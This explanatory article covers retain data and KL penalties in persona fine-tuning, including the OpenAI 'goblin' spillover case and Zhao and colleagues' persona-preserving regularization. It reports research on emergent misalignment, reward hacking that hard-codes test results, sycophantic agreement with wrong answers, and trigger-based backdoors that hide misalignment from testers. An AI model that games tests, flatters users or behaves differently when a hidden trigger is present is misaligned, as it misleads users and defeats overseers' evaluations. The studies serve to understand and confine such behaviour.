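# Retain data and KL penalties in persona fine-tuning of language models

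## What retain data and a KL penalty do

Persona fine-tuning is further training that gives a language model a character, a trait or a value. Developers use demonstrations (sample answers in the desired manner), preferences (pairs of answers with the better one labelled) or rewards (a score for each answer the model produces). Because the same weights produce every answer, training on one kind of question tends to change the answers to others. To limit this, developers commonly mix in retain data, which are prompts, with or without answers, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Or they add a KL penalty, a term in the training loss that grows as the model's output probabilities diverge from those of the original model.

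Suppose a museum wants a playful chat assistant for its children's pages. It fine-tunes an ordinary polite chat model on a thousand children's questions with playful answers, and the share of answers to children that contain jokes rises from 2 to 95 in 100. Playfulness is the target trait. Uptake is how often the trained model shows that trait where the museum wants it, which here is 95 per cent of the time. The ticket office then uses the same model to answer e-mail, and when a visitor asks for a refund after a death in the family, the model replies with a pun. This is spillover, a change in behaviour on prompts, or under instructions, that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect.

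The museum example is invented, but real products have had the same problem. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention a chatbot that brought up goblins in unsuitable conversations after OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona prompt. They trace such cases to a gap in the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on the training prompts under the developer's chosen system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but does not constrain behaviour on other prompts or under other system prompts.

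The most studied kind of spillover is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained a model to answer harmless programming requests with code that hid security holes. The model then also gave racist and sexist answers, and suggested self-harm, in reply to questions unrelated to code, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) describe in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The harm affects some questions more than others, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) call it "broad (yet uneven)" in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* A short list of test questions can therefore easily miss it. Milder versions can also follow from data that looks harmless. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues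 report that one of them fine-tuned a model on apparently benign "risky" economic decisions, and the model then preferred conspiracy-theory media.

Fine-tuning on code may affect behavior far beyond code because general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. Under this explanation, which Kaczér and colleagues take from Soligo and colleagues, the general solution needs smaller changes to the weights and is more stable once training has found it. If that is right, retain data could work by including examples on which the generally bad persona does poorly, so that the general solution would no longer be the easier one to learn.

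### One objective behind both remedies

A language model reads a prompt $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), then to the token after that, and so on. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these steps. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before the fine-tuning. The general objective is then

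$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{target}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\Big[D\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term trains the model to show the trait. With demonstrations, it is the average negative log-probability of the sample answers; with rewards, it is the negative of the average reward. $R$ is the collection of retain prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, $D$ is some measure of divergence between the two models, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective of this form to study forgetting in general, which it treats as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. Under that definition, losing the ability to do algebra and starting to make puns can both be forgetting, so methods that prevent one may also prevent the other.

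The formula leaves four choices open: which prompts go into $R$, whose answers to those prompts the models are compared on, in which direction $D$ measures the divergence, and how large $\lambda$ is. Two experiments that both report "a KL penalty" can differ on all four.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

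$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the value, so it isn't strictly a distance, though people often call it one. Forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the reference model's outputs. Reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's outputs.

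Go back to the refund e-mails, and sort all possible answers into playful and plain. Suppose the reference model gives a playful answer with probability 0.001 and the trained model with probability 0.1. Then

$$\text{forward: } 0.001\ln\tfrac{0.001}{0.1}+0.999\ln\tfrac{0.999}{0.9}\approx -0.005+0.104\approx 0.10 \text{ nats},$$

$$\text{reverse: } 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.001}+0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.999}\approx 0.461-0.094\approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

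Jokes have become a hundred times more likely, and both formulas contain that ratio. Reverse KL weights it by 0.1, the rate at which the trained model jokes now. Forward KL weights it by 0.001, the rate at which the reference model used to, so the ratio almost vanishes from the sum, and what remains is the modest loss of probability among the plain answers. Reverse KL therefore punishes a new habit harder, here by a factor of nearly four. A few more cases, worked out the same way, show how the two behave:

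| Behaviour | Reference model | Trained model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New habit | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| New habit, stronger | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| New habit, almost unheard of before | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| Lost habit | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

If the reference model joked once in a million refund letters instead of once in a thousand, forward KL would hardly change, while reverse KL would nearly triple, because reverse KL is sensitive to how rare the new behaviour was in the original model. When a habit disappears instead, such as asking a clarifying question one time in ten, forward KL penalises the change more than reverse KL does.

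Zhao and colleagues use both directions, for reasons that fit this arithmetic. They use forward KL in supervised training and reverse KL in reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well. They choose reverse KL there because it penalizes outputs that the original model rarely produces, such as a newly discovered trick for fooling the grader. They also point out that reverse KL is computed on text that the current model writes, which the two-outcome example doesn't show. Once a refund letter has opened with a pun, the rest of the answer follows an opening that the original model almost never produces, so reverse KL has many samples there and forward KL has almost none.

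The terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" also describe training objectives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models after their initial training, shows that ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL and that reinforcement learning minimizes a reverse KL. It also reports work by Chen and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting. Both of these KLs measure the divergence between the model and a new target, which is the demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning and, in reinforcement learning, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model. A KL penalty instead measures the divergence between the model and its earlier version, so the result on forgetting is not evidence against using forward KL as a penalty.

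### Whose answers: the reference model's, or another author's

Many teams never compute a KL divergence. They put retain prompts with answers into the training data and apply the ordinary loss to everything. When the answers are samples from the reference model itself, this is self-generated replay, and it amounts to a forward KL penalty. Marek and colleagues give the derivation in a few lines. For a single retain prompt,

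$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the negative entropy of the reference model's answers. The reference model is frozen, so this term doesn't depend on $\theta$ and has no effect on training. The second term is the ordinary supervised loss, averaged over answers that the reference model wrote. In expectation, the supervised loss on the reference model's own answers therefore differs from forward KL only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient.

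In the refund letter example, samples from the reference model are playful once in a thousand, so the trained model's average loss on them is $-0.001\ln 0.1-0.999\ln 0.9\approx 0.1076$ nats. Subtracting the entropy of the reference model's choice, about 0.0079 nats, gives the same forward KL as before, 0.0997 nats.

Replay is still noisier than an explicit KL term, because it treats each sampled token as the only correct one, while the KL term compares the two models' full next-token probabilities. Marek and colleagues attribute the explicit term's somewhat better results to its steadier gradients. Replay is more convenient, since a developer can sample the answers once, store them, and send them to any fine-tuning service without running the reference model during training. Reverse KL samples can't be prepared in advance this way, because they have to come from the current model and become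 outdated as training changes it.

Now suppose the answers come from another author, with answer distribution $h$: the museum's own ticket staff, say, or a different language model. The average loss on those answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim h}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(h)+D_{\text{KL}}(h\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $H(h)$ is the entropy of the author's answers and again a constant. The loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $h$. The reference model has dropped out of the formula altogether. If the ticket staff write short letters, sign them with a first name and joke in one letter out of twenty, the "retain" data will pull the model towards short letters, first names and a joke in one out of twenty. It does so from the first step. At that moment the model still equals the reference model, so self-generated replay has an expected gradient of zero, while the staff's letters are already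 pushing.

With an explicit KL penalty, it matters much less who wrote the retain text. The penalty compares the fine-tuned and original models' next-token probabilities at each point in the text, and it is zero when they agree, whoever wrote the text. The choice of author affects only which contexts are compared. An experiment by Marek and colleagues supports this. On the same text, which the model had not written, training with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no retain data, while a KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting. Adding ordinary chat data is therefore a different intervention from holding the model's behaviour on that data fixed, unless the model wrote the data.

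### Three places to measure the penalty

A developer can measure divergence on the training text itself, on separate retain prompts, or on prompts under a different system prompt. Only $R$ differs in the formula, but the penalty opposes quite different changes in the model's behavior in each case.

Kaczér and colleagues compute the KL penalty on the training text. In the museum's case, the penalty would compare the two models on the children's questions and their playful answers. This needs no extra data and little extra memory. If the developer trains with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights (the adapter) and leaves the rest unchanged, switching the adapter off restores the reference model, though the comparison takes one more pass through the network. Similarly, Lambert explains that the standard penalty in reinforcement learning compares the models on the answers generated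 during training.

There is an empirical argument for this choice. Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared several forms of supervised and reinforcement learning and found that forgetting of old tasks tracked the model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the *new* task's data, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This suggests that limiting drift on the training prompts might limit damage elsewhere. But the correlation is across training methods, and it doesn't show what happens to the target trait when a penalty reduces the drift. On the training text, the penalty opposes the change that the first term promotes. Kaczér and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't distinguish between types of behaviour change, so it could hinder any task that calls for answers unlike the original model's.

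Azarbal and colleagues instead test a penalty on a limited amount of separate alignment data. For the museum, this data would be refund letters, questions about opening hours, and perhaps a few requests for medical advice. The two terms of the objective no longer conflict, because a model could in principle joke with children and still write every refund letter exactly as before, which would minimize both losses at once. Marek and colleagues argue more generally about learning and forgetting that a large enough model should be able to absorb new data without changing its predictions on the old data. The weakness of this penalty is that somebody has to guess in advance where the spillover will appear, and prompts that nobody thought of are protected only if the penalty's effect itself generalizes.

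Measuring the penalty under a different system prompt is the method of Zhao and colleagues. They train the trait under one system prompt, $s_{\text{tr}}$, and penalize divergence under another, $s_{\text{ref}}$. In supervised training the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_{\text{ref}},x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{\text{ref}},x)\big)\Big].$$

Leaving out the system message for $s_{\text{ref}}$ makes the penalty protect the default persona, which is how a chat model behaves when no system prompt assigns it a character. The same children's question can then appear in both loss terms, with a playful answer under the instruction "You are the museum's guide for children" and the original polite answer without it. The contrast gives the model a cue for when the trait applies. This setup assumes that the developer wants the trait only under some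 instructions. If a company wants a new character in every conversation, with or without a system prompt, it has to change the default persona, and the penalty again works against the training target.

### What λ sets

How much trait a given $\lambda$ costs depends on where the penalty sits. On the training text, with demonstrations and forward KL, the trade can be worked out exactly for a model that is free to set each probability on its own. Let a share $q$ of the demonstrations be playful, and let the reference model be playful at rate $r$ on the same questions. The sum of the two terms is lowest at

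$$\pi_\theta(\text{playful})=\frac{q+\lambda r}{1+\lambda},$$

a plain weighted average. With the museum's numbers ($q=1$, $r=0.02$), uptake comes to 91 per cent at $\lambda=0.1$, 51 per cent at $\lambda=1$ and 11 per cent at $\lambda=10$. The penalty dilutes the trait.

In reinforcement learning with the standard reverse KL penalty, the best policy has a different form. Lambert shows that it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(\text{reward}/\lambda)$. If playful answers to the children earn a reward of 1 and plain ones earn 0, the best policy is playful 13 per cent of the time at $\lambda=0.5$, 53 per cent at $\lambda=0.25$ and over 99 per cent at $\lambda=0.1$. This curve is much steeper, and a fivefold reduction in $\lambda$ takes the penalty from nearly blocking the trait to barely affecting it. An experiment that tries only one value of $\lambda$ could therefore find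 either result.

No such formula exists for separate prompts or for a different system prompt. In those cases, the size of the trade-off depends on how much the weights that produce the joke for the child also produce the answer to the widow, which we can find out only by experiment.

Values of $\lambda$ don't carry over between papers, because they depend on the size of the reward and on whether the code sums or averages the divergence over the tokens of an answer. Zhao and colleagues write their supervised penalty with no coefficient, so its weight is 1, and use 0.05 in reinforcement learning. Marek and colleagues use 10 when they want to minimise forgetting. With replay, the data mix sets the weight. If a share $f$ of equally weighted training examples are retain examples, $\lambda$ is effectively $f/(1-f)$, which is about 0.05 for a mix with 5 per cent retain data and 1 for an even split.

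### Early history

These methods are older than chat assistants. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) added new categories to image classifiers without access to the old training images. They recorded the original network's outputs on the new images and trained the network to keep reproducing them while it learned the new labels, with a larger balance weight favouring the old tasks. This corresponds to a penalty on the training text, and they acknowledged that the new images may sample the old domain poorly. *Sequence Tutor*, by Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016; published at a conference in 2017), used KL control, which is reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from a fixed copy of the pretrained network, to generate melodies and molecules. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and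 colleagues (2019) used the same kind of penalty to train dialogue models on people's reactions in chat. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), combined a per-token KL penalty in the reward with a separate term that kept raising the probability of ordinary pretraining text, because the tuned model had got worse at several public language benchmarks. The team also tried increasing the KL penalty instead. On the two reading-comprehension benchmarks used for the comparison, some setting of the pretraining mix reversed the losses with little reduction in reward, while a larger KL coefficient reduced reward considerably and never fully reversed them. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results.

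## Goblin metaphors: a ChatGPT personality whose style spread, and a test of confining it

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, and until March 2026 one of the choices was "Nerdy". Selecting it added a system prompt telling the model that it was "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to make its models better at this style, and the reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Goblins then began to appear in conversations without the Nerdy prompt, as spillover from training the target trait, playfulness. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reconstructs the case. Zhao and colleagues later trained small models to mention goblins, to study what makes such a habit spread and whether a KL penalty can confine it.

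### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The first sign came in November 2025, when OpenAI checked the newly launched GPT-5.1's answers for verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not very worried at the time, because a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare. One of the phrases users reported, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), was "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

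With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common again, and this time OpenAI checked which users were getting them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it. If the model had picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. However, a third of the mentions were in responses to users who had not chosen Nerdy.

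OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it scored the outputs with creatures higher. (Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI writes only of a "reward signal" and doesn't mention human raters.)

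This reward explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI had applied it only under that prompt. To see whether the style was transferring, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. One would expect this if training had added about the same amount to the log-probability of creature words whatever the system prompt was. For example, if the rate with the Nerdy prompt doubled from 4 in 100 answers to 8 in 100, a rate of 5 in 10,000 without it would double to 10 in 10,000. The prompt still makes goblins much more common, but the model has learned to mention them more often with or without it.

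OpenAI describes a second way the tic spreads, through reuse of the model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often in its training samples. OpenAI uses such samples in later supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the tic directly from them. A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also found other tic words (raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons), though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

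It is hard to tell how much each route contributed. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 goblin use fell by 3.2% under the default persona and rose by 3,881.4% under Nerdy. Neither number is in the text of OpenAI's account, so both need some caution. If they are right, the habit hardly spread to ordinary conversations over those releases, whatever the training samples showed, and the reused data would be the more likely cause of the increase in GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet OpenAI found more mentions of creatures in its answers than in those of GPT-5.4, even with the Nerdy conversations excluded.

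### The fixes, and what a KL penalty could have caught

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex's developer prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the full instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when the creatures are clearly relevant to the query.

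Filtering words and forbidding them both require knowing what the unwanted habit is. OpenAI doesn't mention a KL penalty, retain data or other anchoring, either in the original training or as a remedy. The training may still have had a KL penalty, since such penalties are common in reinforcement learning. The incident is therefore evidence that a reward under one system prompt can affect answers under others, but it doesn't show whether anchoring works.

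A modest penalty also might not have caught the habit early. Suppose that the default persona mentions a goblin in 1 answer out of 2,000 and that training doubles this to 1 in 1,000. If we sort answers only by whether they mention goblins, forward KL is about 0.00015 nats and reverse KL about 0.00019, compared with 0.10 and 0.37 nats for the jokes in the museum's refund letters. A small tic that people find memorable can therefore add almost nothing to a KL penalty. If a developer also uses each new model as the reference for the next one, the drift can build up over several releases without being large in any of them.

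A KL penalty on the Nerdy training would not have stopped goblin metaphors from spreading through reused outputs either. Once the demonstrations for the next model include goblin-filled samples, the developer is teaching it to use those metaphors, and the remedy is to filter the data.

### The persona hierarchy hypothesis

A hierarchy of personas may explain why a change trained under one system prompt also shows up under others. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Zhao and colleagues start from a similar picture and add a default persona that influences behaviour under every system prompt, with local personas below it that particular prompts call up, such as a noir detective or a counsellor. On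 this account, a behaviour appears widely if fine-tuning changes the default persona, but stays mostly within the system prompts used in training if fine-tuning changes only a local one.

Training the museum's chatbot to be playful under a bland prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" should spread the playfulness widely, because the persona behind that prompt is nearly the same as the default one. The playfulness should spread less if the chatbot is trained under an elaborate prompt about an excitable dinosaur who guides children, because more of the change can be confined to the dinosaur persona.

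To test the hypothesis, Zhao and colleagues need a measure of spread, which they call narrowness. Let $r(s)$ be the rate of the trained behaviour under system prompt $s$, let $s_{\text{tr}}$ be the training prompt, and let $S$ be a set of other prompts. Then

$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}})=r(s_{\text{tr}})-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}r(s),$$

in percentage points. The first term is uptake, and the second is the average rate under other system prompts. A narrowness near zero means that the training prompt makes no difference. The number is hard to interpret without its two parts: a model at 90% and 80% gets the same score of 10 as a model at 10% and 0%, although a developer would think very differently of them.

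They trained four behaviours:

- For *goblin mentions*, they had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer general user requests under an instruction to always include a goblin, and kept only the answers that did.
- For *concise reasoning*, they used 4,802 short, correct solutions to mathematics problems. Here narrowness is the percentage by which answers are shorter under the training prompt than under the others.
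- For *sycophancy*, they used 1,000 conversations in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant agrees with praise. At test time the user's answer is wrong, and the measure is how often the model agrees anyway.
- For *reward hacking*, they used answers that exploit the stated test instead of solving the task, for instance a palindrome checker that simply lists the test cases and their expected results.

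With fifteen training contexts and two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this makes 120 fine-tuned models. For each training prompt they also measured how far its persona lies from the default one. They recorded the model's internal activations in a band of middle layers (11 to 19 of Qwen's 36, 6 to 14 of Llama's 32), derived a "persona vector" for each prompt, and took the distance between the vectors. The greater the distance, the narrower the generalization tended to be. Pearson's correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract has a correlation with "similarity" to the default persona, but the conclusion makes clear that narrowness goes up with distance.)

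They chose the middle layers because of an experiment on a Qwen model trained to hack rewards. They replaced the activations at one layer with those of the original model on the same input, then let the rest of the computation run. This reduced the hacking only when the layer was in the middle of the model. At layer 16, replacing the activations on the tokens that open the assistant's turn lowered the rate from 72% to 46%. The middle layers therefore contribute to the hacking, though much of it remained even after this replacement.

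In a linear fit, a correlation of 0.72 means that distance accounts for about half of the variance in narrowness, and 0.59 means about a third. A developer could use distance to rank candidate system prompts by how likely a trait is to leak out of them, but much of the variation would remain unexplained. Zhao and colleagues likewise treat distance as a predictor of relative narrowness, not as a calibrated estimate of how far a given behaviour will spread. The strength of the correlation also varies between datasets.

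### Moving a persona closer to the default

The correlation could have other causes. Prompts far from the default may just be more unusual text, which a model can more easily recognise as a cue. Zhao and colleagues therefore also changed the distance and looked at how this affected later training.

One experiment had two training stages, the first under the default prompt and the second under another prompt. When both stages taught goblin mentions, narrowness after the second stage fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of this is unsurprising, because the first stage had already brought goblins to 46.4% of answers under the off-target prompts. But the second stage raised that rate by a further 21.6 points, to 68.0%, whereas the same training on a fresh model left it at 0.4%. The evidence that the second stage spread to other prompts is weaker for reward hacking, where narrowness fell from 51.0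 points to 5.8 but the second stage added only 6.5 points to an off-target rate that was already 64.5%.

The pairs in which the two stages taught different behaviours are more informative, since goblin training can't teach a model to accept wrong arithmetic. Narrowness still dropped in those pairs, by varying amounts. When goblin training came first, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4. The goblin stage also moved the persona vectors of the later prompts closer to the default, as the hypothesis predicts.

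In another experiment, they deliberately reduced the distance. They first trained the model to respond to 8,000 pieces of ordinary web text under a prompt such as "Playful Mentor", the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, as it would with no system prompt. Then they trained the target behaviour. Narrowness fell in all nine conditions. For reward hacking, it fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 under Playful Mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 under "Competitor", a persona who loves contests. Aligning Playful Mentor with other personas had less effect overall than aligning it with the default. As a further control, they aligned two personas unrelated to the training prompt with each other, which left the distance nearly unchanged and did not reliably reduce narrowness.

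This is better evidence than the correlation for a shared component, because the web text taught neither goblins nor reward hacking. The alignment stage is a form of self-generated replay in which the model trains on its own default answers, but under the persona's prompt instead of the default prompt. A team that does this to keep a new character sensible could make any traits it later trains into that character more likely to leak.

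### Confining a behaviour with a penalty under the default prompt

If training spreads a behaviour by changing the default persona, then keeping that persona fixed should stop the behaviour from spreading. Zhao and colleagues base a method on this reasoning, which they call persona-preserving regularization. In supervised training, the model learns the behaviour under one system prompt, while a forward KL penalty keeps its answers under a different, default system prompt close to the original model's. They also tested replacing the penalty with self-generated replay under the default prompt.

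Zhao and colleagues do not say which user inputs they apply the penalty to. Their formula for the task loss specifies a dataset, but their formula for the penalty averages over inputs $x$ without giving a source. The appendix lists the learning rate, batch size and LoRA adapter size, but not where these inputs come from. If they are the same requests as in the task data, only the system prompt indicates whether the model should mention a goblin. If they are general text, like the web pages in the alignment experiment, the protection has to generalise to new requests as well as to new system prompts, which would be a more impressive result. Anyone reproducing the method would have to try both.

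For the main test they chose "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt. This is a hard case for confinement, since the prompt hardly differs in meaning from having no prompt at all. The results, in per cent for the two rates and percentage points for narrowness, were:

| Model and behaviour | Anchor | Training prompt | Other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | None | 56.0 | 39.4 | 16.6 |
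| | Forward KL | 61.0 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| | Replay | 62.7 | 4.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen, reward hacking | None | 69.0 | 69.5 | −0.5 |
| | Forward KL | 74.2 | 10.7 | 63.5 |
| | Replay | 85.1 | 9.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama, goblins | None | 60.1 | 50.5 | 9.6 |
| | Forward KL | 64.0 | 6.1 | 57.9 |
| | Replay | 64.7 | 5.4 | 59.3 |
| Llama, reward hacking | None | 87.9 | 87.1 | 0.8 |
| | Forward KL | 86.7 | 24.5 | 62.2 |
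| | Replay | 86.7 | 25.0 | 61.7 |

Without an anchor, the models hacked rewards as often under other prompts as under the one used in training. Either anchor reduced spillover by more than 70% in every row. Uptake rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell by 1.2 points in the other two. The small rises may be noise, because Zhao and colleagues don't report variation across repeated training runs for this table, but the falls in spillover are too large for that to matter much. Replay and the explicit penalty did about equally well, except that uptake of Qwen's reward hacking was 11 points higher with replay.

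The average for other prompts includes the default prompt, which the penalty protects directly, so it slightly understates the rate on unseen prompts. The appendix lists seventeen test prompts for goblins. Even if the default rate were zero, the other sixteen would average 4.8% for Qwen instead of 4.5%. For Llama's reward hacking, which has sixteen test prompts, the average would be 26.1% instead of 24.5%. The unseen prompts are varied and include a noir detective, a Python programmer, a merchant, a string of random characters, the sentence from the Nerdy prompt and, for goblins only, the anti-creature instruction from Codex.

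These experiments do not replicate what happened at OpenAI. They use demonstrations instead of a reward, and they make goblins appear in more than half of the answers, whereas OpenAI was dealing with a verbal tic. The Nerdy prompt is also much more distinctive than "You are a helpful assistant". In the two-stage experiment, when a fresh model was trained to mention goblins under prompts other than the default, they appeared in only 0.4% of answers outside those prompts, even with no anchor. A single round of supervised training under a colourful persona may therefore not leak much. This would fit the blog's figure for the default persona up to GPT-5.4, and it makes the earlier training and the reused outputs more likely causes of the spread.

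### The same penalty on a hidden trigger

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on backdoors, where a developer or an attacker trains a model to misbehave only when a trigger is present. They fine-tuned Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, with a trigger as the system message, and then measured emergent misalignment by asking the model general questions outside finance. They compared the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger with the average rate under five other system prompts, again including the default.

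Ordinary fine-tuning made poor backdoors because the model often gave misaligned answers even without the trigger. When the trigger was "The session number is 849172.", the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with it and 48.8% without it. Adding the penalty changed these rates to 68.8% and 3.3%. The penalty also reduced misalignment without the trigger from 49.3% to 4.6% for a random code string, from 40.3% to 2.1% for a specific date, and from 27.7% to 2.4% for an unusual persona (a homunculus born of alchemy). Averaged over the four triggers, the misalignment rate with the trigger hardly changed, from 61.4% without the penalty to 62.7% with it.

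This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to confine a trait to one context, and it extends the method from a verbal tic to broad misalignment. It also means that the penalty doesn't reduce misalignment in the context where training put it. A tester who doesn't know the session number would see the model misbehave about 3% of the time and might conclude that the anchor had solved the problem.

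### Why protecting one prompt may protect others

The penalty applies only under the default prompt, yet goblins became rare under a noir detective's prompt that neither loss term covered. Under the hierarchy hypothesis, this happens because the detective's persona is partly made of the default one. Without the penalty, the easiest way to learn to mention goblins is to change the part they share. The second loss term penalizes that change because it also brings goblins into the default answers. Training then has to find a change that depends on the words "You are a helpful assistant", and the detective's prompt doesn't activate it.

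*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) provides some independent support for a shared component. It studies a method that ties an unwanted trait to a specially trained word, so that the trait should not appear when the word is absent. The trait still appeared without the word, to varying degrees. It appeared more in models whose internal state, measured at the start of an answer with no system prompt, had shifted further in a direction associated with recklessness. The rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.94 across the six combinations of model and task. Each correlation is based on only six training set-ups, so 0.49 is weak evidence by itself, but all six correlations were positive.

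A simpler explanation, which needs no hierarchy of personas, would also fit the results in the table. The model may have learned to treat one exact sentence as a password and to fall back on its original behaviour for everything else. Protecting a remote persona, such as the homunculus, instead of the default could help distinguish the two explanations. If the default persona is special, this should have less effect on the other prompts. Protecting the homunculus should work about as well as protecting the default if all that matters is a contrast between the password and something else. Zhao and colleagues protect only the default in their supervised experiments, so this remains untested. The alignment experiment, where the default was the most effective target, is indirect evidence for the hierarchy.

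Neither account easily explains why Llama still hacked the test in a quarter of its answers under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues report only the average, so the rate could be low under most prompts and high under a few that resemble the training prompt, such as "You are a tool-using AI assistant". Rates for each prompt would help show whether the protection weakens gradually as prompts differ more from the default or fails for particular prompts similar to the training one.

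### Contexts that are not system prompts

In all these experiments, a context is a fixed system prompt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a context can also be implicit. It may build up over several turns of conversation, or come from the way a user frames a question or from a document in the prompt. They leave open whether persona distance predicts generalization across implicit contexts. To test this, researchers would first have to define the training context and the unseen ones, which is harder with conversations than with system prompts.

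This problem would soon arise at the museum. Under the guide prompt, a child might ask what happened to the sick penguin. A joke would be out of place, but the penalty doesn't apply there, and the joke would count as successful uptake when measuring narrowness.

There is evidence that models learn implicit contexts, and that mixing in benign data can encourage this. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were harmless. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. It did give misaligned answers to slightly changed versions, 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in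 the maritime industry. The model had picked out the feature that separated the harmful examples from the benign ones, even though no system prompt mentioned fish.

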